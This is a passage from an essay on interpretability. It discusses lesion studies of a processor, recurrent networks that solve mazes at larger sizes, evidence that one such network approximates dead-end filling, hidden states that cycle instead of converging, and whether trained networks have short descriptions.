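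None of the methods recovered the processor's basic cycle of fetching an instruction, decoding it, and then changing its internal state or communicating with the outside. They also did not show how gates form an adder or how the adder forms part of the arithmetic unit.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors and that they recorded only the start of each game. They also think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation at every step. COG's tasks come closer to this because a tester can choose questions that differ in one operator.

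The study is stronger evidence against discovering a procedure from lesions and recordings than against testing one that someone has already proposed. Jonas and Kording write that the right structure would be fairly easy to test if one had a way of guessing it. For example, someone who suspects that certain transistors hold a number about to be added could change that number and check the sum. The study includes no such edit. Tests of a proposed procedure can still mislead if nobody proposes the right one. A tester who never thought of B would accept the usual account of it.

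Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. For COG, a tester could build small networks like A and B by setting their weights by hand, then run the planned tests on both. If both networks give the same results, the tests can't show which of the two procedures a trained network uses.

### Maze solvers outside their usual mazes

Two procedures that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on others, as has happened with recurrent networks that solve mazes. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) showed that such networks can solve harder problems than those in their training data. But early versions trained on 9 by 9 mazes could solve mazes only up to 13 by 13, and they often lost a correct solution if they ran for too long.

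Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave their network the maze again at every update so that the problem couldn't be lost from its memory. They also trained it partly from states it had reached after a random number of updates, which makes it less likely to rely on a count of its steps. After training on 9 by 9 mazes, such networks solved 97% of 59 by 59 mazes on average. One setup also solved 74 of 100 mazes measuring 201 by 201, and 20 of its 26 incorrect solutions had only one wrong pixel.

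Bansal and colleagues also edited the hidden state. When they set it to zero after the network had solved a maze, the network solved the maze again. When they replaced it with the state from another maze, the network returned to the solution for its input maze. They concluded that the network had learned a scalable algorithm and that its state converges to a fixed point. In a comparable test on Sudoku, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model mostly failed to recover from a swapped state.

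The results show that the network keeps reading the maze and that its method works at many sizes, but they don't show which method it uses. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested a trained network from the 2022 study on other kinds of mazes. All the training mazes had a start at a dead end and no loops. When they let the start be anywhere, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Some of these starts were presumably still dead ends, which the network handles well, so its failure rate on the other starts must have been above 28%. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they added loops, and running the network for longer didn't help.

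The network's failures on mazes with loops suggested that it was using dead-end filling, a method that repeatedly fills in any open square with only one open neighbour, except for the start and the goal. A side passage of three squares is filled in three rounds, starting from its closed end. In a maze without loops, this eventually leaves only the route. But every square on a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the method never fills in the loop. The network's answers also contained the loops.

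Knutson and colleagues compared the network's output with that of dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The two matched in 98.8% of cases, including many in which both were wrong. The shared errors are the strongest evidence here, because any correct method gives the same answer on a maze with only one solution. Reporting the agreement on mazes with loops separately would therefore be useful. If half of the mazes had no loops and the network solved them all, the agreement on the other half would be 97.6%.

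However, dead-end filling works just as well when the start isn't a dead end, and the network often fails in those cases. Knutson and colleagues therefore say that the network has learned the method only approximately.

They also found that the network's state usually doesn't converge to a fixed point. They examined 100 mazes of each size after more than 3,000 updates. At 9 by 9, the state had settled in 15 of them and was alternating between two points in 79. At 59 by 59, it had settled in none and was alternating in 98. Yet with this many updates, the network solved all the test mazes of the usual kind, so it doesn't have to settle to get the right answer. Settling doesn't guarantee a right answer either, because a different design always reached a fixed point but made mistakes on large mazes.

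For someone tracing a hidden state, this means that a search for states with F(h, x) = h can miss where the network ends up. With a two-point cycle, the state returns only after two updates, so the search has to look for

F(F(h, x), x) = h.

A rule that stops the network once its state barely changes would also never take effect, because each update moves the state by the distance between the two points.

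### Approximate accounts and computations without a short description

Dead-end filling may still be a useful account of the maze network, since it predicts the right answers and many of the wrong ones. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position, which is to judge an explanation by how well it lets people predict or control a network, even if other explanations would do equally well. They cite a dispute over trained mappings as an example. Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that swapping values can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the explanation misrepresents how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

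This position is reasonable if the error is measured on the inputs the account will be used for. The figure of 98.8% was not measured on mazes that start in the middle of a corridor, where dead-end filling predicts success but the network often fails. A designer who trusted the account on those mazes because of that figure would be misled.

The opposing view is that some computations have no description short enough for a person to understand. Jonas and Kording write that guessing a model and testing it may eventually succeed if the brain is simple, but may never converge if it isn't. Results from the maze networks give this view some support. When Knutson and colleagues added even a few loops to the training mazes, the networks became much more accurate on varied mazes but worse at extrapolating to larger ones, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' behaviour to any algorithm.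 Rodrigues and Kang's claim that computation in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model is distributed over many features is also consistent with this view.

Failing to find a short description of what the retrained networks do doesn't show that none exists. Dead-end filling was easy to recognise because people already used it and had named it. The retrained networks might follow an equally simple method that nobody has described, or a simple method with many exceptions. To test whether a short description is possible, a researcher could write descriptions of increasing length and measure how well each predicts the network's behaviour on new mazes. If accuracy rises only slowly with length, that is some evidence that no short description is adequate, at least among the kinds tried.

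How precisely we need to describe a network depends on what we want to do with it. The description "It stores the first colour and compares it with the second" predicts the answers of A and B equally well for all 19 colours. If a developer adds a twentieth colour, A may be able to handle it with one of its unused codes, but B has no unit in which to prepare the answer.
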